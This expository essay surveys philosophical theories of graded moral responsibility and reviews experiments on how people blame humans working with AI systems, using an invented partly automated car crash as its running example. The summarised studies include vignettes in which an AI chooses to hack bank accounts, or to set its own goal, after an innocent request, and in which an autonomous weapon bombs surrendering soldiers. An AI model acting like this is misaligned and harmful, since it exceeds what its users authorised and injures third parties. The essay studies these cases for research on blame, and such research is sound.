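Marcia and Thomas each promised to pick up a friend at the airport, and neither turned up. Marcia had serious but not debilitating depression and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas knew he ought to go, but watched one of his favourite films on television instead. Coates and Swenson think both are responsible for breaking their promises, but that Thomas is more responsible and more blameworthy.

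Both meet Fischer and Ravizza's minimum, which has two parts. A person has to be receptive to reasons, recognising them in a pattern that an outsider could understand. They also have to be reactive to reasons, but this requires only that in at least one possible situation, reasoning in the same way, they would act on a sufficient reason to do something else. Marcia was receptive, because she recognised that her promise was a good reason to go and that she had been failing her other friends too. She was also reactive, because even in her depressed state she would have left her apartment if it had been on fire, or if a credible caller had offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour.

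Coates and Swenson measure how reactive people are by how different things would have had to be for them to act on a sufficient reason. Thomas would have gone to the airport if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something duller had been on television. Marcia would have kept her promise only if a fire or a fortune had been at stake. Much more would have had to change for her to act on a sufficient reason, so she is less responsible than Thomas. This is also what Coates and Swenson mean when they say that keeping the promise was harder for her.

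They judge this distance by overall similarity and have no unit for it. An extra blade of grass on someone's lawn adds very little distance, while a brief suspension of gravity adds a lot, even if everything else stays the same. The theory can therefore rank Marcia below Thomas, but it can't give either a numerical score such as 0.3.

A more selfish Thomas is a problem for the theory. Suppose he cared so little about his friends that, like Marcia, he would have left the couch only for a fire or a million dollars. According to the theory, he would then be no more blameworthy than Marcia, because he would be as far from keeping his promise as she was. But most people would think his extreme selfishness made things worse.

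Coates and Swenson give a partial answer when they discuss racists who no longer see any reason to treat people equally. Someone who dulled their own sensitivity to reasons through years of hateful thoughts is still responsible, just as someone who ties themselves to a chair still has their obligations. If Thomas made himself selfish in a similar way, his responsibility isn't reduced. If his upbringing made him selfish, Coates and Swenson would probably accept that he is somewhat less responsible, since they still blame a racist in the American South before the Civil War, but less than a racist today.

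### Alexandra and Davis

Reactivity doesn't explain every difference in blame. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Either would have stopped if they had noticed the security cameras, and noticing them would have required only a little more attention, so the two are about equally reactive in this respect. Coates and Swenson still think Alexandra is less blameworthy, because she is less receptive to reasons.

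Receptivity can vary in two ways. One person may recognise a wider range of reasons than another, as a wine expert does when choosing a bottle. The pattern of reasons a person recognises can also make more or less sense. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a football ticket, but sees no problem with $1,001, has hardly grasped the reason. Someone with little money who objects to $1,000 but not to $500 is easier to understand, but still less sensible than someone who objects to both. Coates and Swenson think young teenagers tend to recognise fewer moral reasons than adults do and apply them less consistently.

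### Extending the theory to machines

Coates and Swenson explicitly set aside degrees of knowledge, although they think knowledge may also affect how responsible someone is. Receptivity is a capacity to see facts as reasons, and a person can have it without knowing the facts. For example, nobody had told the driver in the stopped-truck crash that the car often misses stationary vehicles, but the driver would have seen at once that this was a reason to watch the road.

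An extended theory would have to settle whether a person's beliefs may change when we look for the nearest situation in which they act differently. If the driver's beliefs stay fixed, that situation may be one in which a passenger shouts, but if they can change, it may be one in which the driver had read a paragraph in the handbook. Keeping beliefs fixed tests how well the driver could act on what they knew, while letting them change also tests how easily they could have known more. It seems better to measure the two separately.

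A separate distance could measure how easily a person could have known more. It would be the smallest change after which they would have known the relevant fact. The product manager only had to open a file. A driver whose handbook gave only a general warning was much further from knowing, because the carmaker would have had to write a different handbook. Comparing these distances would show who was in a better position to understand the car.

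Some changes would have to be excluded. Suppose the test engineer nearly phoned the manager on the morning he approved the car, but decided against it. The manager was then very close to knowing about the fault, but the engineer's hesitation surely doesn't make him more blameworthy. Coates and Swenson deal with a similar problem by ignoring facts that had no causal role in what the person did. For knowledge, it might be enough to count only changes in the person's own conduct.

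The idea of an intelligible pattern applies more easily to automated driving. A driver who expects the car to fail to detect stopped trucks but not stopped vans resembles the person who objects to $1,000 but not $1,001. The driver has one correct belief about the car but little understanding of it.

### What someone would have done and what moved them

In *Mechanical Choices*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore also grades responsibility by what would have happened if things had been different, but he considers differences in the person's own mind. He asks how strongly someone would have had to want to choose differently to do so, and how firm an intention they would have needed to carry out that choice. The weaker the desire and intention needed, the more responsible they are. On this view, a court that calls someone either responsible or not is drawing a line on a continuum.

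Moore's account suits the problem of supervising a partly automated car. Suppose a driver intends to watch the road, but their attention drifts within minutes. If a slightly firmer intention would have kept their eyes on the road, they were well able to watch it. But people are bad at monitoring a car that does most of the driving, so even a very firm intention might have failed, in which case the driver has a substantial excuse.

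Critics of accounts like Moore's use a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose the product manager approves the car to get a bonus. Unknown to him, someone has put a chip in his brain that would have made him approve it if he had begun to want strongly to refuse. The chip never activates. With the chip in place, no desire, however strong, would have led him to choose differently, so on Moore's account he has an excuse. But a chip that did nothing can't make him less responsible for a decision he made for money.

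Moore could reply that we should keep the manager's own make-up fixed and ignore the chip. The critics can then replace the chip with part of his make-up, such as a dormant compulsion that only a strong wish to refuse would have triggered.

The alternative is to look only at what actually caused the action. Carolina Sartorio's *Causation and Free Will* (2016) provides the main idea, that the absence of a reason can be a cause. Someone who would have refused a slice of cake if it were poisoned eats it partly because it isn't poisoned, which is not true of someone who eats compulsively. On a graded version of this view, people are responsible for an action to the extent that reasons, and absences of reasons, caused it, so a person whose action was caused largely by a craving is only partly responsible.

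Neither approach grades understanding. A driver who wrongly believes that the car brakes for everything may act entirely on what they take to be good reasons when they look away, and a slightly stronger wish to watch the road might have changed their mind. On both approaches, they are then highly responsible for looking away, however little they knew about the car. Whether they are also responsible for the crash depends on what they could foresee.

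### Difficulty and fair opportunity

Two people may be equally responsive to reasons even if one has a much harder task. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that blame depends partly on how difficult the right action was and how much sacrifice it required. She thinks even fine-grained measures of reasons-responsiveness, including Coates and Swenson's, fail to capture difficulty.

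Difficulty and sacrifice are easy to tell apart in the manager's case. He might have been able to delay the release with one email but lost his job for it, or he might have had to argue with the directors for weeks without sacrificing anything else. Learning about a system can also be difficult. If the full test report were 400 pages of statistics, he would have a better excuse for relying on the summary than if it were six pages of plain English.

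But some difficulties are no excuse. If the manager found the report hard to read only because he didn't care about the people in other cars, his trouble concentrating is part of what is wrong with him. Difficulty seems to reduce blame when it comes from a person's circumstances or from an impairment, but not when it comes from the attitude we would blame them for.

In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) hold that a person is responsible for wrongdoing if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. This requires the ability to tell right from wrong, the ability to act accordingly, and a situation free of pressures such as serious threats. A person need only have these abilities, because if responsibility also required using them, anyone who failed to do so would have an excuse. Since the abilities and pressures come in degrees, Brink and Nelkin conclude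 that responsibility does too. They suggest that an ideal criminal court might have more verdicts than guilty and not guilty.

Brink and Nelkin disagree with Coates and Swenson about the standard Marcia has to meet. Coates and Swenson accept, for the sake of their theory, that a willingness to flee a fire may be enough for minimal reactivity. Brink and Nelkin call this standard implausible and think it should require a person to act regularly on good reasons in a range of situations. In their view, someone who could resist an urge only under threat of imminent death is not responsible, or not fully responsible. They would therefore be inclined to excuse Fred, the man whose fear kept him from his daughter's wedding, and a more severely depressed Marcia might fall below their minimum.

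This matters for supervising drivers, who can nearly always react to something. A half-asleep driver would probably wake up if the car caught fire. That might count as minimal reactivity on the weaker standard, but it is poor evidence that the driver had a fair opportunity to notice a stopped truck.

### A formula for blameworthiness

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, provides a formula in which a person's beliefs directly affect the result. In slightly simplified notation, the degree of blameworthiness of an action *a* for an outcome *φ* is the largest value, over all the alternative actions *a*′, of

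*δ*(*a*, *a*′) × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*,

where

*δ*(*a*, *a*′) = max(0, Pr(*φ* if *a*) − Pr(*φ* if *a*′)).

The terms have the following meanings:

- *a* is what the person did, and *a*′ is something else they could have done.
- *φ* is the bad outcome.
- Pr is the probability of the outcome before the person acts, given some set of beliefs about how the world works.
- *δ* is the amount by which *a* makes the outcome more likely than *a*′ does. It is 0 if *a*′ is no safer.
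- *c* is the expected cost of an action, such as effort, time or danger.
- *N* is a number that the assessor chooses, larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less costs count as an excuse.

The fraction reduces blame when the safer action would have required a greater sacrifice. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Whether Tom died depended entirely on whether Bob acted, so *δ* is 1, but the sacrifice required was so great that Bob's blameworthiness can be close to 0.

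In an invented case, *φ* is the outcome that at least one serious crash into a stationary vehicle occurs during a car's first year on sale. The product manager can approve the car's driving feature as it is, cap its speed, or cancel it. The full test report and its summary support different estimates of the risk of *φ*.

| Action | Cost | Chance of a crash, from the summary | Chance of a crash, from the full report |
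|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Cap the speed | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cancel | 60 | 0 | 0 |

He approves it. If *N* is 100 and we use the estimates from the summary, comparing approval with a speed cap gives

(0.15 − 0.05) × (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.08.

Comparing it with cancellation gives 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. The larger figure counts, so his blameworthiness is 0.08. If he knew what was in the full report, its estimates give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the speed cap and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for cancellation, so his blameworthiness is 0.40, five times as high for the same decision.

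The results also depend on the choice of *N*, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept is partly subjective. If *N* were 1,000, costs would hardly count, and his failure to cancel the feature would raise the second result from 0.40 to about 0.56.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also leave open whose beliefs to use. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may prescribe a drug without reading the warning that would have saved the patient. In such cases they would use the beliefs that the person should have had. An investigator therefore has to settle most of the moral question, whether the manager should have read the full report, before choosing between 0.08 and 0.40.

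The formula gives a better result for the test engineer than a score for understanding does. She knows that the chance of a crash is 0.60. Suppose she reasonably believes that taking her report to someone more senior would lower it only to 0.55, at a cost of 10. Her blameworthiness for not doing so is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. She understands the fault better than the manager does, but she could expect to make much less difference to the chance of a crash.

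However, the formula's score is closer to a measure of how much a person could have been expected to reduce the risk of a particular harm, adjusted for what they would have had to sacrifice to do so. It doesn't measure how much blame they deserve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that someone who diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, is fully blameworthy for that death, even though most people think diverting it is reasonable. The programmer who made a cancer program err towards false alarms could also score highly for a false alarm despite having made the right choice.

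### Combining control with understanding

An investigator who has scored understanding and control separately needs a rule for combining the scores. Three simple rules give different results for the stopped-truck crash.

| Person | Understanding × control | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Test engineer | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Product manager | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

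The manager is the most responsible under every rule. He is nearly twice as responsible as the driver if we multiply, but only a third more responsible if we take the average. The engineer is more responsible than the driver under two of the rules and equally responsible under the third.

Averaging is the easiest rule to reject. A journalist who had studied the car's faults closely might score 0.9 for understanding and 0 for control. Her average would be 0.45, the same as the driver's, although she had nothing to do with the crash. Multiplying the scores or taking the lower one correctly gives her 0.

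Choosing between the product and the minimum is harder. Suppose the engineer learns the last few details of the fault and her understanding rises from 0.8 to 1. The product rises from 0.24 to 0.3, while the minimum stays the same. This favours the minimum, because more study of a fault she had already reported shouldn't make her more responsible. But suppose the truck had been visible for much longer, so that the driver's control was 0.9. The minimum stays at 0.3, although the driver had a far better chance to avoid the crash. The product rises from 0.18 to 0.27, which seems more sensible.

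Multiplying the scores is also appropriate only if they measure different things. If an assessor lowered the manager's control score because the manager didn't know enough to see the need for a delay, multiplying it by his understanding score would count his ignorance twice. Taking the minimum partly avoids this, since it uses only the lower score.

Brink and Nelkin suggest another possibility, that the level a person needs on one dimension depends on their level on the other. They point out that adolescents may be less able than adults to resist peer pressure, so the same pressure might excuse a teenager but not an adult. They also think an obvious, unprovoked wrong may require less competence than a difficult case.

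The understanding a person needs may similarly fall as their control rises. A manager with months to decide can ask questions, so he may need to know very little before we can expect him to act. A driver with three seconds has to know already what the car is about to do. Suppose, for example, that the understanding a person needs is 1 minus their control. The driver then needs 0.4 and has 0.3, the engineer needs 0.7 and has 0.8, and the manager needs 0.3 and has 0.5. The engineer and the manager meet the requirement. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would have excused the manager, even though he was best placed to prevent the crash.

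None of these rules accounts for what people did with their control and understanding. Brink and Nelkin describe desert as the product of two independent factors, wrongdoing and responsibility, so a person who did nothing wrong deserves no blame, however responsible they are. Unless the engineer should have pushed harder for a lower speed limit, she did nothing wrong and deserves no blame. The manager released a car after reading a warning about it, so he deserves much of the blame that his degree of responsibility allows.

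Experiments can show how ordinary people combine control and understanding, but not whether they are right to do so.

### Avoidable ignorance

All the rules in the table share the proportional view's problem of rewarding people who learn less. Suppose the manager's control is 0.7 whatever he reads. If he had read the full report, his understanding would have been 0.8 and the product 0.56. He read only the summary, so his understanding is 0.5 and the product is 0.35. If he had read nothing, his understanding might have been 0.2 and the product 0.14, a quarter of his responsibility had he read the full report.

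This is especially hard to accept if he left the report unread so that he could later say he didn't know. If we scored what he was in a position to understand, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do with the lazy doctor, the product would be 0.56 whether or not he read the report.

That may go too far the other way, because a manager who reads about the danger and approves the car anyway seems worse than one who carelessly skips the report. Brink, in his later book on fair opportunity, holds that people with the capacity to recognise a wrong can be to blame without being aware of it. Husak (2025) objects in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* by comparing pairs of people who do the same wrong with the same abilities and opportunities, where only one knows that it is wrong. He thinks the one who knows is more blameworthy. His cases are about moral ignorance, but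 ignorance of a dangerous fault seems at least as good an excuse.

A compromise is to count only part of what the person failed to learn. Let *U* be what they understood, *P* what they were in a position to understand, and *k* how much they were at fault for the difference, from 0 to 1. Their adjusted understanding is

*U* + *k*(*P* − *U*).

If *k* is 0.5 for the manager, reading only the summary gives him an adjusted score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and a product of about 0.46. Reading nothing gives him 0.5 and a product of 0.35. He still gains by staying ignorant, but much less than before. If he stayed ignorant deliberately, *k* is presumably close to 1 and he gains almost nothing. For a driver whose months of uneventful driving gave them little reason to open the handbook, *k* might be 0.1 or 0.2. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has a way to measure *k*. But it separates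 how much a person understood from how far they are to blame for what they didn't understand, which a single score for understanding does not.

Another reply is to keep the manager's low score for the crash but blame him for failing to learn what the report said. He had almost complete control over whether to read it, and he only had to realise that it might describe a danger. He can therefore be seriously to blame for not reading it, and if the crash was a foreseeable result, his responsibility for it can trace back to that choice.

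This reply depends on what the manager had in mind when he skipped the report. In *Recklessness and Responsibility* (2024), a doctoral thesis supervised by Brink and Nelkin, Albuquerque argues that people are to blame for an outcome only if they believed at the time that their conduct was risky in a general way and were disposed to believe in the specific risk. The belief doesn't have to be explicit, and they don't have to think that the risk was unjustified. The manager may well meet this standard for the crash. He had read about "reduced performance" with stationary objects and knew that many drivers looked away, so he could have worked out the specific risk. The driver knew that looking away was risky in general, but after eight months of the car always slowing for traffic, they may not have been disposed to believe that it would drive into a truck.

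Albuquerque also discusses people who know that they are risking ignorance but don't realise that their ignorance could hurt anyone. He thinks we can criticise how such people form their beliefs, but that they are not to blame for the resulting harm. A manager who skipped the report because he assumed it was about fuel consumption would be one of them. Excusing him seems lenient, because his job is to approve cars and he ought to have checked what the report was about. But he is to blame for not checking only if he knew enough to see that he should. If he didn't, we have to look for an earlier failure, perhaps in his training, and that search won't necessarily lead to someone who knew enough and did nothing.

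Blaming people for failing to learn also makes luck more important. Suppose two managers each leave a test report unread out of laziness. One report describes a fault in the brakes, the other a fault in the cup holders. If each manager is to blame only for not reading, they deserve the same blame, even though the first released a car that put somebody in hospital. We could blame him more only by counting the injury itself against him, because nothing he knew or chose distinguishes him from the other manager.

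## How people assign blame to humans with partial control or understanding

If ordinary people apply a threshold, they should blame an operator only once the operator understands enough, whereas if they grade responsibility, their blame should rise steadily with the operator's understanding. Researchers usually study these judgements with vignettes, short invented stories in which something goes wrong, followed by questions about who is responsible. Most of the experiments on AI vary how much control a person had, and hardly any vary only what the person understood.

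### The hospital triage experiments

The experiments closest to the tracing condition appear in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymised summary of a conference talk. Participants read about a hospital whose AI system, Astra, sorts patients by urgency. It wrongly classes a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. The candidates for responsibility are the system, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

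In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions. The nurse had to authorise Astra's decisions (a human "in the loop"), could step in when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no control once the system was running ("out of the loop"). Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar in the first two versions, but both differed sharply from the out-of-the-loop version.

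Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings, was above 1.39 for the nurse and above 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Presumably the nurse got less blame when out of the loop and the people behind the system got more. Ratings of Astra were effectively the same in all three versions.

These participants hardly cared whether a human approves each decision or only supervises, a distinction that regulators and scholars give a lot of weight. The participants may be right, because Douer and Meyer's calculations suggested that the two arrangements can give an operator the same influence over what happens.

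The second experiment, with 520 people, used the same three versions and also varied whether the hospital's arrangements satisfied the tracking and tracing conditions. Violating these conditions made no detectable difference to ratings of the nurse or Astra, but it increased blame for the IT staff and the board. The effects were statistically clear but small. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in the ratings associated with one factor after setting the others aside, was 0.021 for the IT staff and 0.034 for the board. The summary calls this "pronounced", although the usual benchmarks are 0.01 for a small effect and 0.06 for a medium one. In terms of Cohen's *d*, the effects are about 0.29 and 0.38, around half the size of the loop effects for the same people, or less.

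These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the tracing condition. The condition implies that if nobody properly understands a system, there may be nobody to hold responsible, yet participants blamed the designers and the board more. Participants may have blamed them for putting a poorly controlled system into a hospital, much as one might blame a manager for approving a driving feature that nobody understood well enough.

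The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because it varied tracking and tracing together. A triage system that fails the tracking condition doesn't respond to the right reasons, and people could blame its designers for that even if someone understood it perfectly. Separating the two effects would require versions in which only one condition fails. The summary also describes tracing as requiring someone who understands the system's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, but leaves out whether that person understands that they are answerable.

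Anyone in the chain can satisfy the tracing condition, so the nurse's own understanding need not have differed between the versions, which makes the lack of an effect on the nurse less surprising. The talk was to cover more scenarios and control arrangements, with 3,700 participants in total.

### An autonomous weapon in three countries

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, studied how people assign blame when a machine takes a human's place. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon could do something that would be a war crime if a human did it, yet no one could justly be held responsible. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced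 human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". After exclusions, 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) rated moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the machine, EMEX2, less responsible than Woods, with Cohen's *d* of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But they still held the machine partly responsible. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from the midpoint in Japan, even though very few philosophers think such a machine can deserve blame.

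Participants held General Smith more responsible when he sent the machine, EMEX2, than when he sent the human pilot, Woods. The effect was similar in the United States (*d* = 0.58), Japan (*d* = 0.70) and Germany (*d* = 0.73). Kneer and Christen write that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system, but their results for the general suggest the opposite. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with the human pilot, because participants held Smith less responsible for EMEX2's bombing than they held Woods for his own. The average rating for general and pilot together hardly changed between versions, but in the EMEX2 version some of that responsibility fell on the machine.

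Smith's ratings look graded, since participants held him more responsible than a general who sends a human and less responsible than a human who drops the bomb. But participants had to guess how well he understood EMEX2. Some may have pictured a commander who had tested it for months, and others one who had barely read the manual.

### What the person could have foreseen

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people directly about foresight. In their stories, an AI system hacks bank accounts after dealing with a user. About 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions and gave ratings from 0 to 100.

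| Version | Blame for the user | User's ability to foresee the outcome | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 81 | 47 |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 42 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 41 | 73 |

Users were blamed less when they foresaw less, as expected on both readings. But a user who orders a crime also differs in intention from one who makes an innocent request, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of what the user knew. In the third version, the user didn't even set the goal, yet was blamed almost exactly as much as the user who asked for money.

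*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) comes closer to separating knowledge from control. Its seven experiments, with 2,668 participants in total, compared three people whose vehicle injures a pedestrian: the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them was driving. Participants still held the users of driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, even when the vehicle was empty, and this was true of both Chinese and South Korean participants. They did so because they expected these users to foresee the possible consequences of using a driverless car, not because they thought the users had more control.

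Participants seem to have cared about what the user ought to have foreseen, which gives some support for scoring what people were in a position to understand. This evidence is indirect, because the stories changed the vehicle and not the user's knowledge, and an ordinary taxi also has a human driver to blame.

Neither the threshold nor the graded reading predicts the result of a mock-jury study about radiologists. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 people read about a radiologist who mistakenly sees no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI system has flagged as abnormal. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with about 53 per cent when the radiologist had also looked before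 seeing the AI's result. The more thorough radiologist had better grounds for a judgement but got less blame for the same mistake. Understanding gained by taking care can apparently reduce blame, and a responsibility score that simply rises with understanding would miss this.

The most important distinction for the tracing condition is between people who could have learned about a danger and people who couldn't. Li's dataset in *Responsibility attribution after intelligent machines' misbehavior* (2025) records whether participants saw manufacturers as malicious, reckless, ignorant with access to knowledge, or ignorant without access, and how much responsibility they thought the manufacturers should bear. But participants already inclined to blame a manufacturer might be more likely to see it as reckless, so a stronger test would tell participants what the manufacturer knew and could have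 found out.

### One option or several

Overseers may judge themselves by how much choice they seem to have. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency the screen showed six possible actions, such as changing the flight. Depending on the group, an AI safety system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Overseers could also reject every action, but they rarely did.

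People with one option felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six. Going by the test statistic that Faas and colleagues report, the number of options accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the ranked answers. But there was no significant difference between people with two, four and six options, so felt responsibility rose in a single step between one option and two. Faas and colleagues rigged the last emergency so that every action led to a crash, which means that people with one option differed from the rest only in appearing to have no choice.

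The step resembles the one in the triage experiments, where blame depended on whether the nurse had some control but hardly on how much. It also resembles Carro and Lagnado's results, in which a user who had not chosen the crime got about the same blame whether or not they had set the goal. These three patterns don't establish that people apply a threshold, especially since failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. All three also concern control rather than understanding. And Carro and Lagnado's users below the step still got an average blame of about 50, whereas under a strict threshold they would get 0.

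Feeling responsible differs from being responsible, as the simulator study of drivers' own sense of control also suggests. Designers could exploit this difference by giving overseers only one good option and one useless one. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

### What a middling rating can mean

An average of 50 may not mean that people think the user was half responsible, because a scale of this kind encourages intermediate answers. Kneer and Christen asked "to what extent" someone was responsible, which assumes that responsibility comes in degrees. A participant who thinks it is all or nothing can pick 1 or 7, but if she can't decide whether General Smith is responsible, she may well pick 4 to express her doubt. Someone else may pick 4 because they think Smith is responsible without qualification but deserves only moderate blame, which is how Fischer and Ravizza would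 describe him.

Averages can also hide disagreement. In an earlier study with 50 participants, Carro and Lagnado used the version in which the user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking. The average blame for the user was 45, with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 34.9. Answers spread evenly along the scale would have given a standard deviation of about 29, and answers of only 0 or 100 would have given about 50. At most slightly more than half of the participants can have answered between 35 and 55. This rules out broad agreement that the user was somewhat less than half to blame, though it doesn't prove that there were two opposed camps.

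Another mock-jury study shows how averaging can make all-or-nothing judgements look graded. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that two groups, of 652 and 682 people, considered a case in which a patient sues a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. When an AI system had also missed the brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that this fell to a third when participants also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Each juror had to take a side. But if we score a verdict for the patient as 7 and a verdict for the radiologist as 1, the average falls from 4 to 3, and anyone who saw only the averages might conclude that jurors had held the radiologist modestly less responsible.

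The way researchers ask about blame also affects the answers. In the experiments for *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a human-like mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, they then also blamed the company behind it less if they had to divide blame among the parties, but not if they rated each party separately. An experimenter who only asked people to divide blame could easily misread a party's smaller share as a sign that people thought it had a better excuse. People may also divide blame without being asked to. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming either a human or a machine lowered the blame people gave the other.

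Participants may sometimes just be repeating what the story told them. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of an invented legal decision, acknowledges that its questions about opportunities to review or override the AI closely resembled the descriptions participants had just read. The study also changed the AI's function, the human's authority and the chances to intervene together, so, as in the triage experiment, their effects can't be separated.

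A better experiment could use the stopped-truck crash and change only what the driver knew. The driver might know nothing about the car's faults, or know that it sometimes brakes late, that it often misses stationary vehicles, or exactly when it misses them. Each participant would read every version and say whether the driver was responsible at all, then how much blame the driver deserved. If most participants switched from "no" to "yes" at some point and assigned increasing blame after it, their judgments would roughly match the floor-plus-scale view. If nearly everyone said "yes" as soon as the driver knew anything, and blame rose steadily with knowledge from there, the proportional view would fit better. Seeing all the versions might prompt people to make distinctions they wouldn't otherwise make, so each person in a second group should see only one.

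### Popular blame and fair blame

Even a perfect experiment can't settle whether people blame the driver fairly. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that observers blame a human more if the human could in theory have taken over from the machine. That theoretical option is of little use to a driver who had three seconds to react. A carmaker could create a moral crumple zone by adding a manual mode that hardly anyone can use in time, which would make the public readier to blame the driver.

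TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment on partly automated cars in which people mainly blamed the driver for crashes, even though they accepted that the automation made drivers less able to avoid them. These judgements aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a driver with reduced control may still have seemed better placed to prevent the crash than anyone else in the story. But participants might have blamed someone else if they had known what the product manager had read, and when.

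## Whether graded responsibility closes responsibility gaps or only shrinks them

People who blame the driver for a crash may want somebody to bear more responsibility than anyone involved deserves. Under the mismatch definition, that shortfall is a responsibility gap, and most of it remains if a manager is only slightly responsible for the crash. Under the absence definition, a gap exists only if no one is responsible at all, so the manager's slight responsibility is enough to close it.

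### Gaps in which no one is responsible

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines what he considers one important kind of gap. A situation gives rise to it if and only if

1. a merely minimal agent does *x*;
2. no one is responsible for *x*; and
3. if a human person had done *x*, that person would have been responsible for it.

A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does. Himmelreich assumes that autonomous weapons are agents of this kind. In his example, a drone on patrol mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. A human who decided to do this would probably be responsible, but the drone cannot be, so there is a responsibility gap if nobody else is responsible.

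The first condition excludes floods and landslides, but Himmelreich admits that it does not exclude animals. A stray dog that bites a child could therefore create a responsibility gap, which is one reason he hesitates to call gaps bad in themselves.

On this definition, there is a simple argument that the graded reading closes nearly every gap:

1. A gap exists only if no one is responsible for the harm.
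2. On the graded reading, anyone with some understanding of the system and some control over it is responsible for the harm to some degree.
3. Anyone who is responsible to some degree is responsible.
4. Nearly every autonomous system has somebody in its design or use with some understanding and some control.
5. Therefore, almost no harm leaves a gap.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A slightly bent spoon is bent, but a man who is 1.5 metres tall has some height without being tall. If "responsible" works like "tall", many people could each have a responsibility score of 0.02 for a crash without any of them being responsible for it. Himmelreich stays neutral on whether responsibility comes in degrees, so his definition doesn't settle whether "responsible" works this way.

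The floor-plus-scale view rejects the second premise. In the crash with the stopped truck, a floor of 0.4 for understanding excludes the driver but leaves the test engineer and the product manager responsible, so there is no gap. Raising the floor to 0.85 excludes all three, which creates one.

Even if the argument works, it closes gaps too easily. Suppose the only person with any responsibility for a fatal crash were a salesperson who scored 0.1. There would be no gap on the absence definition, but to the victim's family this would seem little different from nobody being responsible.

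Himmelreich has a better way to close the gap without relying on degrees. He counts a commander as controlling an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur without that order. By this test, the commander does not control whether these particular soldiers are bombed, but she does control whether there is a risk of such a bombing, because there is none unless she sends the drone. Similarly, the product manager could not control this crash, but he did control whether cars that often miss stopped trucks went on sale.

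Himmelreich says that control over a risk "partly" grounds responsibility. He means that control, along with other things such as knowledge, makes the commander responsible, not that she is only partly responsible. Creating a serious risk also gives someone much more to answer for than having a trace of understanding does.

### Gaps in which responsibility falls short

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, credits the philosophers Köhler, Roughley and Sauer with introducing the mismatch definition in 2018. They set out two conditions, the second of which has alternative versions:

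1. It seems fitting to hold some person or persons to account for something to some degree, *D*.
2. Either
   - (a) there is no one whom it is fitting to hold to account for it, or
   - (b) some people appear accountable for it, but the extent to which everyday thinking makes it fitting to hold them individually to account does not match *D*.

Da Silva reads these as necessary conditions for a gap and doubts that they were also meant to be sufficient. In his own definition, a gap arises when the amount of responsibility that leading accounts of moral responsibility can attribute to "any person or collection of persons" does not match the amount that robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. Taken literally, this definition also covers a person who is more responsible than *D*, but Da Silva is clearly concerned with deficits.

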